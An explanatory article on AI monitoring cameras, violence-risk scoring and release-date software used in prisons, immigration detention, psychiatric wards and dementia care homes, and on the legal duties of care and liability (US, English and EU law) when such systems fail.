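# Duties of care when AI systems watch over or decide about people in custody

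## Custody and the AI systems used in it

A person is in custody when an institution controls their movement and daily needs and they cannot freely leave, whether by law or in practice. This includes people in prisons, immigration detention centres, locked psychiatric wards and many care homes for people with dementia. The custodian is the public body or company that holds the person and runs the institution. It owes that person a duty of care, a legal or moral obligation to take reasonable steps to keep them from harm. Custodians increasingly carry out parts of this duty with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as cameras with software that monitors for emergencies, tools that score how likely someone is to be violent, and programs that calculate the day a sentence ends. The supplier, usually a separate company, makes or sells the system.

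### What makes a situation custody

Someone in custody cannot leave, cannot choose another provider, and depends on the institution for food, medicine and rescue. In a prison, a court order keeps the prisoner inside, the prison service chooses the prison, and prisoners rely on staff to open the door for meals, medicine and help at night. The definition covers people whether or not they have been convicted. In *The Carceral Automaton*, an overview of digital technology in prisons, McKay (2022) notes that prisons usually hold defendants refused bail alongside convicted offenders.

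An immigration detention centre holds people while officials decide whether they may stay in the country, or arrange their removal. Detainees do not choose their centre, and officials may move them far from their lawyers or families. If they fall ill, they can use only the centre's clinic, and some cannot describe their symptoms in a language the staff understand.

A locked psychiatric ward holds some patients who are detained against their will under mental health law and others who agreed to come in. The door is locked for both groups, and a voluntary patient who expects doctors to detain her as soon as she asks to leave is not much freer than a detained one. Staff hold the medicines and decide which belongings patients may keep, sometimes including the phones they would use to call for help.

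Dementia care homes are the hard case, and the definition includes the words "in practice" because of them. Often no judge has ordered a resident to live there and she is not formally detained. Her daughter may have chosen the home. But the resident cannot leave on her own, because she cannot remember the code for the front door and could not manage the journey anyway. Someone else would have to choose another home for her, and if she has no visitors, there may be nobody to do it. She may need staff to bring her drinks, and if she falls, she will lie there until one of them comes. Not every care home resident is in this position. A man who walks to the shops each morning and could move out next month is a customer and is not in custody, even if he lives in a care home.

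### What the systems do

The label "AI" is used loosely in this field. The UK's Ministry of Justice counts ordinary statistical models as a form of AI, according to evidence that the Prison Reform Trust (2025), a British charity, gave to a parliamentary committee. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state's corrections department does not describe its new risk tool as AI, although Recidiviz, the nonprofit that helped develop the tool, says its own wider platform uses AI. The label matters very little to a person in custody compared with whether the software's output changes how staff treat him, so simple rule-following programs are included here alongside systems that learn from data. The systems can be grouped by whether they watch people, assess and decide about them, or allocate care.

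Watching systems detect changes that need an urgent response, such as a fall, a fight or a dangerous change in breathing. Many use vision-based monitoring, in which cameras and software track a person's movement, and sometimes pulse and breathing, without touching them. The best-known product in English psychiatric wards is Oxevision, from the company Lio. The *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), from the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, records that Oxford Health, a public hospital body (or "trust"), now has the cameras in 25 of its 26 mental health wards. Other trusts have reduced their use. North East London's trust has removed Oxevision from most of its wards after an internal review, though it keeps the cameras on by default in seclusion rooms and in the rooms that receive people detained in a crisis. Data given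 to the inquiry suggest that half of England's mental health trusts have used the system, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, put current use at around 40% of trusts. Both figures could be correct if some trusts have since stopped using it.

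Some monitoring systems use sensors other than cameras. In *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, a guide for inspectors last updated in August 2025, England's health and care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), describes radar devices in development that show staff a stick figure or a dot instead of a picture. The CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* lists wearable devices and sensor systems among the alternatives to ward cameras. Care homes have fall detectors, which may be a pendant worn by the resident or a sensor in the room.

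Prisons started earlier and with more ambitious plans. In 2022 McKay reported trials of patrolling robots in South Korea and Hong Kong, a Chinese prison that continuously tracked every inmate, and a Singaporean project for a "prison without guards". American jails are now looking at more modest systems. In July 2026 Harris County, Texas, whose jail has faced years of scrutiny over deaths and short staffing, asked suppliers for information about cameras that could alert staff to medical emergencies. The county has not committed to buying any (ABC News, *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response*, 2026).

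Systems that assess prisoners and help decide about them are less visible than those that watch them, but probably affect more people. In England and Wales, a program called the Violence in Prisons Estimator predicts how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the coming year, based on age, past violence in custody, assault rates and time spent inside. A second program uses the estimate to recommend a security category, which a member of staff confirms or overrides. The Prison Reform Trust reports about 50,000 first categorisations a year and 83,000 later reviews. According to a UK government press release, such predictions will help officers to "intervene or move prisoners before violence escalates". These two responses to a prediction would affect a prisoner quite differently. An officer who intervenes might sit down and talk to him, while a move could mean losing his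 workshop job and his place near his family.

Michigan began a pilot of its own tool in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. A prisoner's security level there affects how freely he can move and which training he can join. Reports of the pilot disagree about what the state hopes to gain. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gives the aim as a 30% cut in the risk of violence, whereas Cartwright reports a claim that predictions will become about 30% more accurate. Cartwright adds that the department has not explained how it got the figure. The two claims differ because more accurate predictions reduce violence only if someone acts on them well.

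Custody software varies considerably in how much it leaves to human decision. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a program, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), to recommend whether to detain or release a person, and an officer then decides. In Louisiana, a program's risk rating can automatically make a person ineligible for parole. InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting that includes an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, describes a 70-year-old wheelchair user with severe sight loss and no disciplinary record who lost his eligibility this way after the program rated him a moderate risk of reoffending.

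Calculating release dates also belongs in this section, because sentencing law is complicated enough that staff get the dates wrong. The Ministry of Justice's *Releases in error* (2026) counts 179 people whom prisons in England and Wales released by mistake in the year to March 2026. That count leaves out anyone whom a prison kept past the proper date. The report also says that the Calculate Release Dates Service, a program that automates the calculation, now covers 98.5% of sentence types. The ministry gives no figure for how often the program's dates are right, only the phrase "exceptional accuracy". In June 2026 the UK government was still working to make the program reflect new sentencing legislation.

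Some systems determine how much care each person gets. In a care home this is usually staffing software, which converts a score for each resident's needs into hours of care and then into a roster. If the score is too low, too few staff are on duty at night. Prisons also have systems of this kind, such as the Recidiviz tools Cartwright describes, which help agencies connect people with education, transitional housing and employment. Systems installed to watch people can also come to affect how much care they get, without anyone announcing the change. Hospital trusts told the CQC's researchers that ward cameras saved staff time, or that they expected them to, and a manager with a tight budget can use that saving to put fewer staff on the night shift. The CQC's guide for inspectors says that custodians should not use the technology with the aim of cutting staff numbers, which suggests that some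 are tempted to.

### How the systems go wrong

A monitoring system can make two basic errors. A false alert is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, for example because the patient has rolled over or pulled a blanket over her head. A miss is a real emergency for which the system raises no alarm. Engineers can make the software more sensitive so that it misses fewer emergencies, but it will then also raise more false alerts.

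Because emergencies are rare, nearly all alerts can be false even when the software never misses an emergency. In a hypothetical ward of 20 bedrooms, one false alert per room every two nights adds up to ten a night and 300 a month. If one patient a month has a real emergency and the software detects it, nurses will find nothing wrong at 300 of every 301 alerts.

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alerts. It can make a working alarm almost as ineffective as one that fails to detect the event. An unanswered alarm gives no protection, whatever the cause. Hits Radio reports that Nina Ali, a solicitor who represents 120 victims in the Lampard Inquiry, says staff muted the alerts for one patient, Elise Sebastian, and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive.

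Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can occur alongside alert fatigue, though the two seem like opposites. A tired nurse may ignore the tenth alert from room 4 and, on the same night, skip the check on room 9 because no alert has sounded there. Automation bias also affects how staff use risk scores. An officer with forty files to get through before lunch may confirm the recommended category without checking it, despite having the power to override it.

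Like false alerts and misses, scoring errors run in two directions. The program can rate a peaceful prisoner as dangerous or a dangerous one as safe. An error that makes a dangerous prisoner look safe tends to come to light, because people on the wing soon hear about it if he attacks someone. An error that makes a peaceful prisoner look dangerous can stay hidden for years, because his good conduct in high security looks like evidence that he belongs there. Anyone who judges scores by the incidents that follow will therefore notice the mistakes that endanger staff and other prisoners sooner than the mistakes that wrong the man himself.

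### Why the same error is worse in custody

All of these errors also happen to people at liberty, mostly without disaster. For example, a woman living at home may have a poor fall-detecting watch. If it gives false alarms, she takes it off, returns it and leaves a bad review, and the supplier loses a sale. If it misses a fall, she has other ways of getting help and may still reach the phone or shout to a neighbour.

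People monitored by camera in custody did not buy the system and generally cannot switch it off. According to the Lampard Inquiry's paper, staff do not always seek consent in the seclusion rooms of East London's mental health trust, and a patient who objects cannot opt out unless clinicians agree. People in custody also have no neighbour to call for help, so if staff have come to rely on the software and it misses an emergency, nobody else will come. The supplier's customer is the custodian, who may be content with a system that saves money and produces tidy records, so the usual market pressure to improve or withdraw bad products is weak. McKay makes a related point about prison phones, where companies have long profited from a captive market.

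Assessments work the same way, but more slowly. A prisoner has only one prison service and one file, so he can't go elsewhere if he is misjudged, as a borrower can try another bank. Daily Press reports an account by Hakim Crampton, of the group Citizens for Prison Reform, of a young man in Michigan who passed his earned release date but did not get parole because his record still placed him in a gang he had had nothing to do with for years. Officials eventually re-examined the label and removed it, and he joined a programme and went home. But he needed an outside organisation to take up his case, and he waited in prison while it did. No AI was involved, as far as the account goes, but software that reads the same file would pick up the same label, and would do so for every prisoner who has one.

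### Three views

Most people who have thought about these systems hold one of three views. One is that AI helps custodians keep people safe, because staff cannot watch every room at every moment and software may be able to cover some of the gaps. Suppliers say this, and so do some bereaved relatives. Tracy Woodson-Smith's son died in the custody of the Harris County jail in 2023, after what she described as a medical emergency. She told ABC News that she favoured anything that might spare another family the same loss.

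Others hold that AI is acceptable in custody only under strict conditions. The CQC takes roughly this position on ward monitoring. It expects an individual care plan or risk assessment for each patient, and proof that in-person care continues. The Prison Reform Trust thinks selective and carefully managed tools could give prison officers more time with prisoners. It wants prisoners to know when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them, and wants an independent arbiter who can order the removal of false information.

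The remaining view is that some tasks must stay with people. The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a British organisation led by people who have used mental health services, argues in *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* that the use of ward cameras must stop at once in all settings. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *Community Groups Call on Commissioners to Stop AI Surveillance in Cook County Jail* (2026) records that a network of campaigners and 84 other organisations asked commissioners in Chicago's Cook County in October 2026 to reject AI video surveillance inside the jail. People who take this view point to the errors, but a more accurate camera would not satisfy all of them. Ali, for example, objects that round-the-clock monitoring without consent "must not and cannot ever replace quality human care".

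## Legal duties toward people in custody, and who answers when software fails

In American and English law, public authorities usually have no duty to rescue people from dangers that the authorities did not create. Custody is one of the main exceptions. The scope of this exception determines what a family can claim, and from whom, when a monitoring system fails.

### Why custody creates a duty

The leading American case, the US Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), concerned a boy who was not in custody. For two years, officials in Wisconsin received reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. A caseworker visited the home nearly 20 times and recorded the injuries she saw, but did little else. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, into a coma and left him with severe brain damage. The court held, by six votes to three, that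 the county had not violated the Constitution, because the clause that forbids the state to take life or liberty without due process of law does not oblige it to protect people from one another.

The majority contrasted Joshua with two men whom the state had confined. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the court had held that prisons must provide medical care because prisoners cannot get their own. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), it extended this reasoning to people committed to institutions against their will. If it is cruel to keep convicted criminals in unsafe conditions, the justices reasoned, the state cannot keep people in such conditions when it has no right to punish them at all. In both cases the duty came from the restraint. A state that stops someone from looking after himself must provide food, clothing, shelter, medical care and reasonable safety. The county knew that Joshua was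 in danger and had said that it would help him, but neither fact created a constitutional duty.

In negligence cases, English judges similarly distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. The UK Supreme Court restated this distinction in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024).

Justice William Brennan, who dissented in *DeShaney*, read the older decisions differently. Nicholas Romeo, the patient in *Youngberg*, had the mental capacity of an 18-month-old child, so he could not look after himself even before the state took him in. In Brennan's view, the hospital owed him protection because it had separated him from anyone else who might have helped. This account fits a dementia care home better than the majority's. A resident may be unable to cook her own dinner because of her dementia, but the locked door keeps her from a neighbour who might have cooked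 it for her.

### What an American prisoner has to prove

A custodian can fail in its duty without owing damages under the Constitution. American prisoners who sue over unsafe conditions rely on the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. They have to prove deliberate indifference, which means that an official knew of a serious risk and disregarded it.

The justices defined the term in the US Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman serving a sentence for credit card fraud, alleged that another prisoner beat and raped her within two weeks of her joining the general population of a men's penitentiary. She sued the officials who had sent her there. A claim like hers has to pass four steps:

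1. The prisoner faced a substantial risk of serious harm. A court judges this from the facts, whatever the official thought.
2. The official was aware of facts from which someone could infer that risk.
3. The official did infer it.
4. The official failed to take reasonable measures in response.

The third step defeats many claims. An official who failed to notice a danger he should have noticed does not violate the Eighth Amendment, however careless he was, because the amendment bans punishments and the court did not think anyone could inflict punishment through a risk he was unaware of. An official who knew of the risk and responded reasonably is not liable either, even if the prisoner came to harm.

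Claimants can prove that an official knew of a risk without his admitting it. A jury may infer that he knew because the risk was obvious, or because it was longstanding and well documented and he had been exposed to the information. The official can respond that he was still unaware of it, or that he knew the facts but believed, however unsoundly, that they posed little risk. He cannot escape liability by refusing to check something he strongly suspects. The Supreme Court's example was an official who knows that staff are using a single needle for everyone's flu shots and refuses to listen to a subordinate who he suspects will explain the danger. He also cannot defend himself by saying that he could not have guessed which prisoner would attack which. Farmer had never warned anyone that she felt unsafe, and the trial judge had apparently treated her silence as decisive. The Supreme Court sent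 the case back because officials can learn of a danger in other ways.

The test is easier to meet when a prisoner asks a court to change a practice before anyone is hurt, because officials who learn of an intolerable danger from the evidence in the lawsuit can hardly keep claiming they don't know about it.

Thirty years after *Farmer*, appeals judges still disagreed about what it required. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, sat as a full court to settle the question and again required recklessness as criminal law defines it, meaning awareness of the risk.

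The Eighth Amendment protects only convicted people. People awaiting trial, immigration detainees and committed patients rely on the due process clauses, under which the tests vary. For treatment decisions about committed patients, *Youngberg* makes professionals liable when they depart substantially from accepted professional judgment. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a person awaiting trial must prove what the jailer actually knew or only what a reasonable jailer would have known. This disagreement matters a good deal for county jails such as Harris County's, which hold many people awaiting trial.

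### What European authorities ought to know

European human rights law bases the duty on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become fixated on a pupil shot the boy's father dead, and the family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop him. The European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must do what can reasonably be expected of them to avoid a real and immediate risk to life that they knew of or ought to have known of, but that this duty must not place an impossible burden on them. The family lost because the court could not identify any stage at which the police knew, or ought to have known, that these particular lives were in immediate danger.

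Later judges applied this operational duty to people in custody. According to JUSTICE's *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation*, a case note from a British law reform charity, *Keenan v United Kingdom* (2001) applied the duty to prisoners at risk of suicide, and *Savage v South Essex* (2009) applied it to psychiatric patients detained in public hospitals. *Rabone* (2012) concerned Melanie Rabone, a voluntary patient who died while on home leave that the hospital had allowed. Mental Health Law Online's *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* reports that the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital could owe the duty even to a patient who was not formally detained, and that it had breached that duty. Her parents had already settled a negligence claim, but the court let them bring the human rights claim as well.

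*Rabone* therefore also covers voluntary patients on locked wards. But the judges in these cases distinguished the deaths this duty covers from ordinary hospital deaths caused by what one of them called "casual acts of negligence". Families must pursue claims over those deaths through negligence law.

Stoyanova's *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* describes "ought to have known" as a constant in the European court's case law on duties to protect. That standard applies to the state's authorities, whereas *Farmer* requires that an individual official actually knew of the risk.

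### Care homes since the 2026 ruling

For twelve years, English law had a fairly simple test for whether a care home resident had been deprived of her liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that the "acid test" was whether she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Lawyers took the ruling to mean that someone who lacked the legal capacity to choose where she lived also could not consent to being kept there. If she met the test, the home needed formal authorisation, and she had a right to challenge it in court.

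On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Assessors must now weigh the type, duration, effects, manner and purpose of the restrictions, and how normal the setting is, and no single factor is decisive. A resident who lacks legal capacity can still give valid consent if she understands her situation well enough to show whether she is happy with it. Nobody may infer her consent where there is serious doubt. The judges also criticised the old test for taking no account of limits that come from a person's own illness rather than from other people.

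The new approach applied immediately. About 400,000 people in England and Wales counted as deprived of their liberty in health and care settings, according to *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026) by 39 Essex Chambers, whose barristers took part in the case. Three charities that had intervened called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. 39 Essex Chambers (2026) explains that the charities cannot take the ruling to the European court because it did not decide any particular person's rights.

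If the resident who cannot remember the code for the front door seems settled, the law may no longer treat her as deprived of her liberty. She still cannot leave, so in practice she remains in custody, and the UK government's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) states that care homes' common law duties of care continue. But the government expects the number of authorisations to fall significantly. An authorisation brings in an assessor and a representative from outside the home, who are the people most likely to ask why there is a camera in her bedroom.

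Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the judges list electronic monitoring, alongside sedatives and physical restraint, among the measures that carers may use in a resident's interests but can also overuse or abuse. Consent to monitoring is particularly hard to judge. Someone who dislikes a locked door can rattle the handle, but a resident who does not know that there is a sensor in her room cannot object to it, so her calm is poor evidence that she accepts it.

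A care home resident who is deprived of her liberty does not automatically get the same legal protection for her life as a prisoner. Jackie Maguire, who had Down's syndrome, lived in a care home under a formal authorisation to deprive her of her liberty. In February 2017, after weeks of symptoms including stomach pains, staff called an ambulance when she had fits. She refused to go to hospital. The paramedics took a doctor's advice and did not force her, and she died the next day. Her mother wanted the inquest jury to comment on the circumstances of her death more fully than a standard verdict allows, which required an arguable breach of the right to life.

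In *R (on the application of Maguire) v His Majesty's Senior Coroner* (2023), the UK Supreme Court found no breach of duty. The court distinguished the operational duty, to protect a specific person from a risk the authorities have notice of, from a "systems duty" to have suitable rules and procedures in place. A care home satisfies the systems duty fairly easily. If staff could have given proper care under the home's procedures, one worker's lapse does not make the procedures deficient. The home's operational duty covered the dangers it had reason to perceive, not every aspect of Maguire's health, and nobody treating her had been on notice that her life was at risk.

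UK Inquest Law Blog's *Supreme Court outlines Art 2 obligations in community & healthcare settings* (2023) said that the ruling had changed nothing. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court hands down ruling on coroner’s inquests* (2023) reported that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Great Britain, was disappointed that such residents would have only the same protection as the general population.

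Monitoring could make it harder for a care home to claim that it had no notice of a risk. A home that puts a fall sensor in a resident's room has already identified falling as a danger to her. It could still claim that it had no notice of an illness the sensor was not meant to detect.

### An alert that nobody reads

Suppose a man is alone in a prison cell with vision-based monitoring. At 2.10 am the software detects that his breathing has become dangerously irregular and sends an alert to a tablet in the wing office, but nobody reads it. An officer finds him dead at 4.00 am, and doctors later conclude that he would have survived if help had reached him by 2.30. The answers below apply the two tests to this invented case and do not report any court's decision.

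Under *Farmer*, an official must have actually known of the risk, and the software's record of the danger does not by itself show that anyone did. An officer who never looked at the tablet did not know the facts, let alone infer the risk from them. He may have been badly careless, but a claim against him for deliberate indifference would probably still fail. Under the operational duty, a court would consider what the authorities as a whole ought to have known, and the device they had installed to warn them of exactly this danger had done so.

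The answers change with what happened to the alert.

| What happened | Deliberate indifference | Operational duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked at the tablet, and no manager knew that alerts were going unread | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
| An officer read the alert and honestly took it for a false one | Probably no breach | Depends on whether a reasonable officer would have checked |
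| An officer suspected a real emergency and chose not to look | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| A manager knew that alerts went unread at night and did nothing | Possibly a breach by the manager | Probably a breach |

Alert fatigue comes close to being a defence under the American test, because *Farmer* protects an official who sincerely believes that a risk is insubstantial. On the hypothetical ward described earlier, 300 of every 301 alerts were false, so an officer who assumes that the next one is false will nearly always be right. The more false alerts the software produces, the more credible his claim that he sincerely believed the risk was insubstantial.

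The argument is weaker where a court can consider what he ought to have done. Only one alert in 301 is real, but ignoring it could lead to a death, and checking it requires only a walk down the corridor. At two minutes each, checking that ward's ten false alerts would take twenty minutes a night. That is hard to call an impossible burden, although an officer alone on a wing of 200 men could make a better case if several alerts sounded at once.

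The manager can be liable without knowing which prisoner will fall ill, but the risk he ignores must be substantial. Whether it is depends on what else the prison was doing to monitor prisoners. If officers still check every cell as often as they did before the cameras were installed, an unread alert leaves prisoners about as safe as they were then. If the prison reduced those checks because it had cameras, an unread alert leaves prisoners with less protection than before, and a manager who knows about both the reduced checks and the unread alerts knows of a serious risk.

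The custodian itself might also be liable. In *Farmer*, the US Supreme Court saw "considerable conceptual difficulty" in looking for a government body's state of mind. For cities and counties it accepts an objective test from an earlier case, *Canton v. Harris* (1989), under which a city may be liable if its staff obviously needed training and did not get it. A county that installs cameras but never tells the night shift who should answer the alerts could plausibly be liable under this test. But *Canton* concerns a city's responsibility for constitutional wrongs that its staff commit, so if no single officer knew enough to commit one, the family may be unable to hold the county liable. Justice Harry Blackmun joined the court's opinion in *Farmer* but wrote separately that responsibility for bad prison conditions is usually diffuse, and that a prisoner suffers the same harm whether or not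 anyone intended it. Responsibility is similarly diffuse when an alert goes to everyone on shift and no one is assigned to read it.

The European claim could fail too. The prison might argue that the missed alert was one officer's lapse within a sound system, which is how the judges in *Maguire* treated several shortcomings in her care. It might add that the man died of an illness, and that the state does not guarantee the healthcare of everyone it holds. That reply would be stronger if the prison had installed the camera to detect fights. Timing also matters. If the man would have died by 2.12 whatever anyone did, reading the alert would not have saved him.

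Families can also sue for negligence, which does not require actual knowledge of the risk on either side of the Atlantic. *Farmer* notes that American tort law judges carelessness by an objective standard. Government immunities block some of these claims, and the rules vary by state.

### Whether buying a monitor raises the standard

Custody creates the duty, so a custodian already owes it before buying a monitor. Under the reasoning in DeShaney, a promise of extra protection adds nothing to the constitutional duty. But a monitor lets the custodian find out more, so a court can expect it to know more.

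An officer who checks each cell once an hour cannot know about a breathing problem that begins five minutes after he walks past. Once monitoring software shows the problem on a tablet, he can no longer truthfully say that he could not have known. Under an "ought to have known" test, the software therefore probably raises the standard he is held to in practice.

*Supreme Court Hands Down Judgment on Scope of Article 2* (39 Essex Chambers, 2023) quotes Lord Sales's observation in *Maguire* that more money would improve almost any system, and that authorities must decide for themselves how to divide limited resources. A family would therefore struggle to argue that the right to life required a prison to buy cameras. But a prison that has already bought them would have little basis for arguing that reading their alerts costs too much.

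American tort law may lead to a similar result. The majority in *DeShaney* accepted that a state which volunteers to protect someone may acquire a duty under its own tort law to protect them adequately. A jail that tells families its cameras will summon help has arguably volunteered to protect the people it holds.

The deliberate indifference standard can give staff a reason not to open alerts. If only actual knowledge counts, they are legally safer when nobody opens an alert than when somebody opens it and ignores it. Farmer's lawyers similarly warned that officials would protect themselves by staying ignorant. The court doubted this, because juries can infer knowledge from an obvious risk and because deliberately not checking is no excuse. The court's answer is more convincing if monitoring software logs every alert and every response. A weekly report to the warden showing forty unanswered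 alerts is good evidence that he knew about them. Cancelling the report because he suspected what it would show would not help him much.

A drawback of a standard of care that rises with a jail's equipment is that some managers may decide it is safer not to buy a monitor, since a jail without one has no log for a family's lawyer to read. This drawback would weaken if reliable monitors became normal in similar institutions, because a court might then treat the lack of one as careless in itself. That depends on whether the monitors prevent deaths, which is an empirical question.

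### When a contractor does the work

Custodians often pay other people to carry out part of their duty. A non-delegable duty is one that stays with the custodian even then. The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the school authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence. Lord Sumption set out five conditions for a duty of this kind:

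1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. The two already have a relationship that places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, including whether it uses its own employees or a contractor.
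4. The defendant has handed a contractor a function that is an integral part of the duty, together with the care and control that go with it.
5. The contractor was negligent in performing that very function.

Lord Sumption thought that prisoners and care home residents were likely to satisfy the first condition, and people in custody will usually satisfy the second and third. The fourth is the difficult one for monitoring software. If a ward pays a company whose employees watch the video feeds at night and phone the nurses when something looks wrong, the company has taken over part of the watching, and the hospital would probably answer for the company's carelessness. If the company only sells the cameras and software, the nurses are still the ones watching. Any failure to answer an alert is then the hospital's own negligence, and *Woodland* is not needed. Even good software misses some emergencies,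 and because of the fifth condition, the hospital is not liable under *Woodland* for a miss that reasonable care could not have prevented.

The American counterpart is *West v. Atkins* (1988). A North Carolina prisoner with a torn Achilles tendon sued a private doctor who held clinics at the prison hospital under contract. The US Supreme Court held that the doctor was acting for the state when he treated prisoners, so the prisoner could sue him for violating the Constitution. It also held that hiring him did not relieve the state of its own duty to provide care. A company whose staff watch prisoners remotely seems to be in a similar position to that doctor, unlike one that only supplies cameras.

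British courts have been slower to settle whether a private prison operator owes human rights duties directly. Andrew Carr died at HMP Birmingham in March 2019 after taking a synthetic drug. The security company G4S had been running the prison, and inspectors had already raised serious concerns about drugs there. His mother sued under Article 2, and G4S asked the court to throw out the part of her claim about the general duty to have protective systems, arguing that this duty could not fall on a private contractor. Hill Dickinson's *Private prison operators may have liability under Article 2*, a law firm's note on *Carr v G4S*, reports that the judge refused. She found it arguable that running a prison is a public function and that the duty could rest on G4S as well as on the government. "Arguable" is a very low bar, and she left the question to a full trial.

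Under the Care Act 2014, a private care home in England performs a public function when it cares for a resident whose place the council has arranged and at least partly funded, so she can rely on Convention rights against the home. A resident whose family arranges and pays for everything generally cannot, and has to use negligence or contract law, even if she lives in the same home and is monitored by the same type of sensor.

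Having several possible defendants can be worse for bereaved families than having one. In *No accountability*, Maynard and Stone, two lawyers who act for such families, describe a typical prisoner who passes between a health trust, a private company, a self-employed doctor and agency staff. When he dies, it is hard to prove that any one of them caused it, and suing all of them is expensive and risky. The lawyers insist that the Ministry of Justice can contract out prison services but not its duties under Article 2. They want the ministry to make one organisation responsible for all healthcare in each prison, with heavy penalties in the contract. A software supplier is another possible defendant, and it holds much of the technical evidence.

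### When the product is defective

A person injured by a defective product can usually claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, but it has long been uncertain whether software is a product. American courts have disagreed, and product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question for its member states by defining software as a product.

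The directive covers products that suppliers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older accounts may give the original date of 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May. Systems already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, so for some years two care homes could have similar monitors but different rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. The directive does not extend to Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older model.

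Several of its provisions suit monitoring systems well. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must take into account any failure to do so, such as a fall detector missing a fall. Courts must also consider the needs of the people the product is intended for, so a sensor sold for dementia care has to work for residents who cannot press a button. Suppliers remain responsible for faulty software updates, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety, as long as the updates are within their control.

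A family with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that a defect is likely. The supplier can rebut either presumption. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

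The directive also prevents a supplier from reducing its liability to an injured person by pointing to a third party's failure. If a company's sensor missed a fall in a care home, the company would be just as liable even if the home was poorly staffed or a nurse should have noticed. Nor can the supplier exclude that liability in its contract with the home. National law determines how the supplier and the home share the cost afterwards.

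The alert in the prison cell is a harder case for the family, because the software worked. Their best argument would be that the product raised so many false alerts that staff were bound to stop reading them. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, and a supplier can foresee that staff will tire of false alerts. The supplier would reply that a more sensitive monitor misses fewer emergencies, and that the custodian chose the sensitivity setting.

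The EU Product Liability Directive mostly does not cover the harm caused by software that assesses people, because it compensates only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data. A prisoner who spends a year too long in high security because of a wrong score has suffered none of these unless the year also made him ill. He has to challenge the decision under the law that governs detention and public decisions, as people held by US immigration authorities have done in litigation over the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA).

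## The view that AI monitoring helps custodians keep people safe

Custodians cannot watch everyone all the time, so staff check on people at intervals. Supporters of AI monitoring worry about what happens between checks. English and American law rarely requires a custodian to buy a monitor, but supporters think a good custodian should want one. Their argument can lead to the stronger claim that going without one is a failure of care.

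Williamson quotes a spokesperson for the supplier LIO, which traded as Oxehealth until August 2025, as saying that patient safety is its "absolute priority". Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety and a mental health nurse by training, told the Lampard Inquiry (2025) that general hospitals have technology everywhere to support their clinicians, while nurses on mental health wards still walk round with pen and paper. She called Oxevision "an assistive tool for staff" and denied that it was about replacing them. The company also claims fewer injuries and assaults, based mostly on evaluations that its customers led.

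Two London hospital trusts call the system a "safety net". The North East London trust initially told staff to keep carrying out every required check and to treat the cameras as protection between checks, according to the Lampard Inquiry's summary of trust evidence. The East London trust, which has the cameras only in seclusion areas, lists an additional safety net among their benefits. Patients do need protection. Counsel to the inquiry quoted an official advisory panel's finding that patients detained under the Mental Health Act die at three times the rate of prisoners.

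The UK Ministry of Justice makes a broader case for AI in prisons in its *AI Action Plan for Justice* (July 2025). According to the Prison Reform Trust's summary, the ministry wants to use predictive tools to estimate the risk of violence, AI assistants to cut paperwork, and learning platforms to tailor prisoners' education. The ministry calls statistical and other predictive methods "a cornerstone of the justice system's digital transformation".

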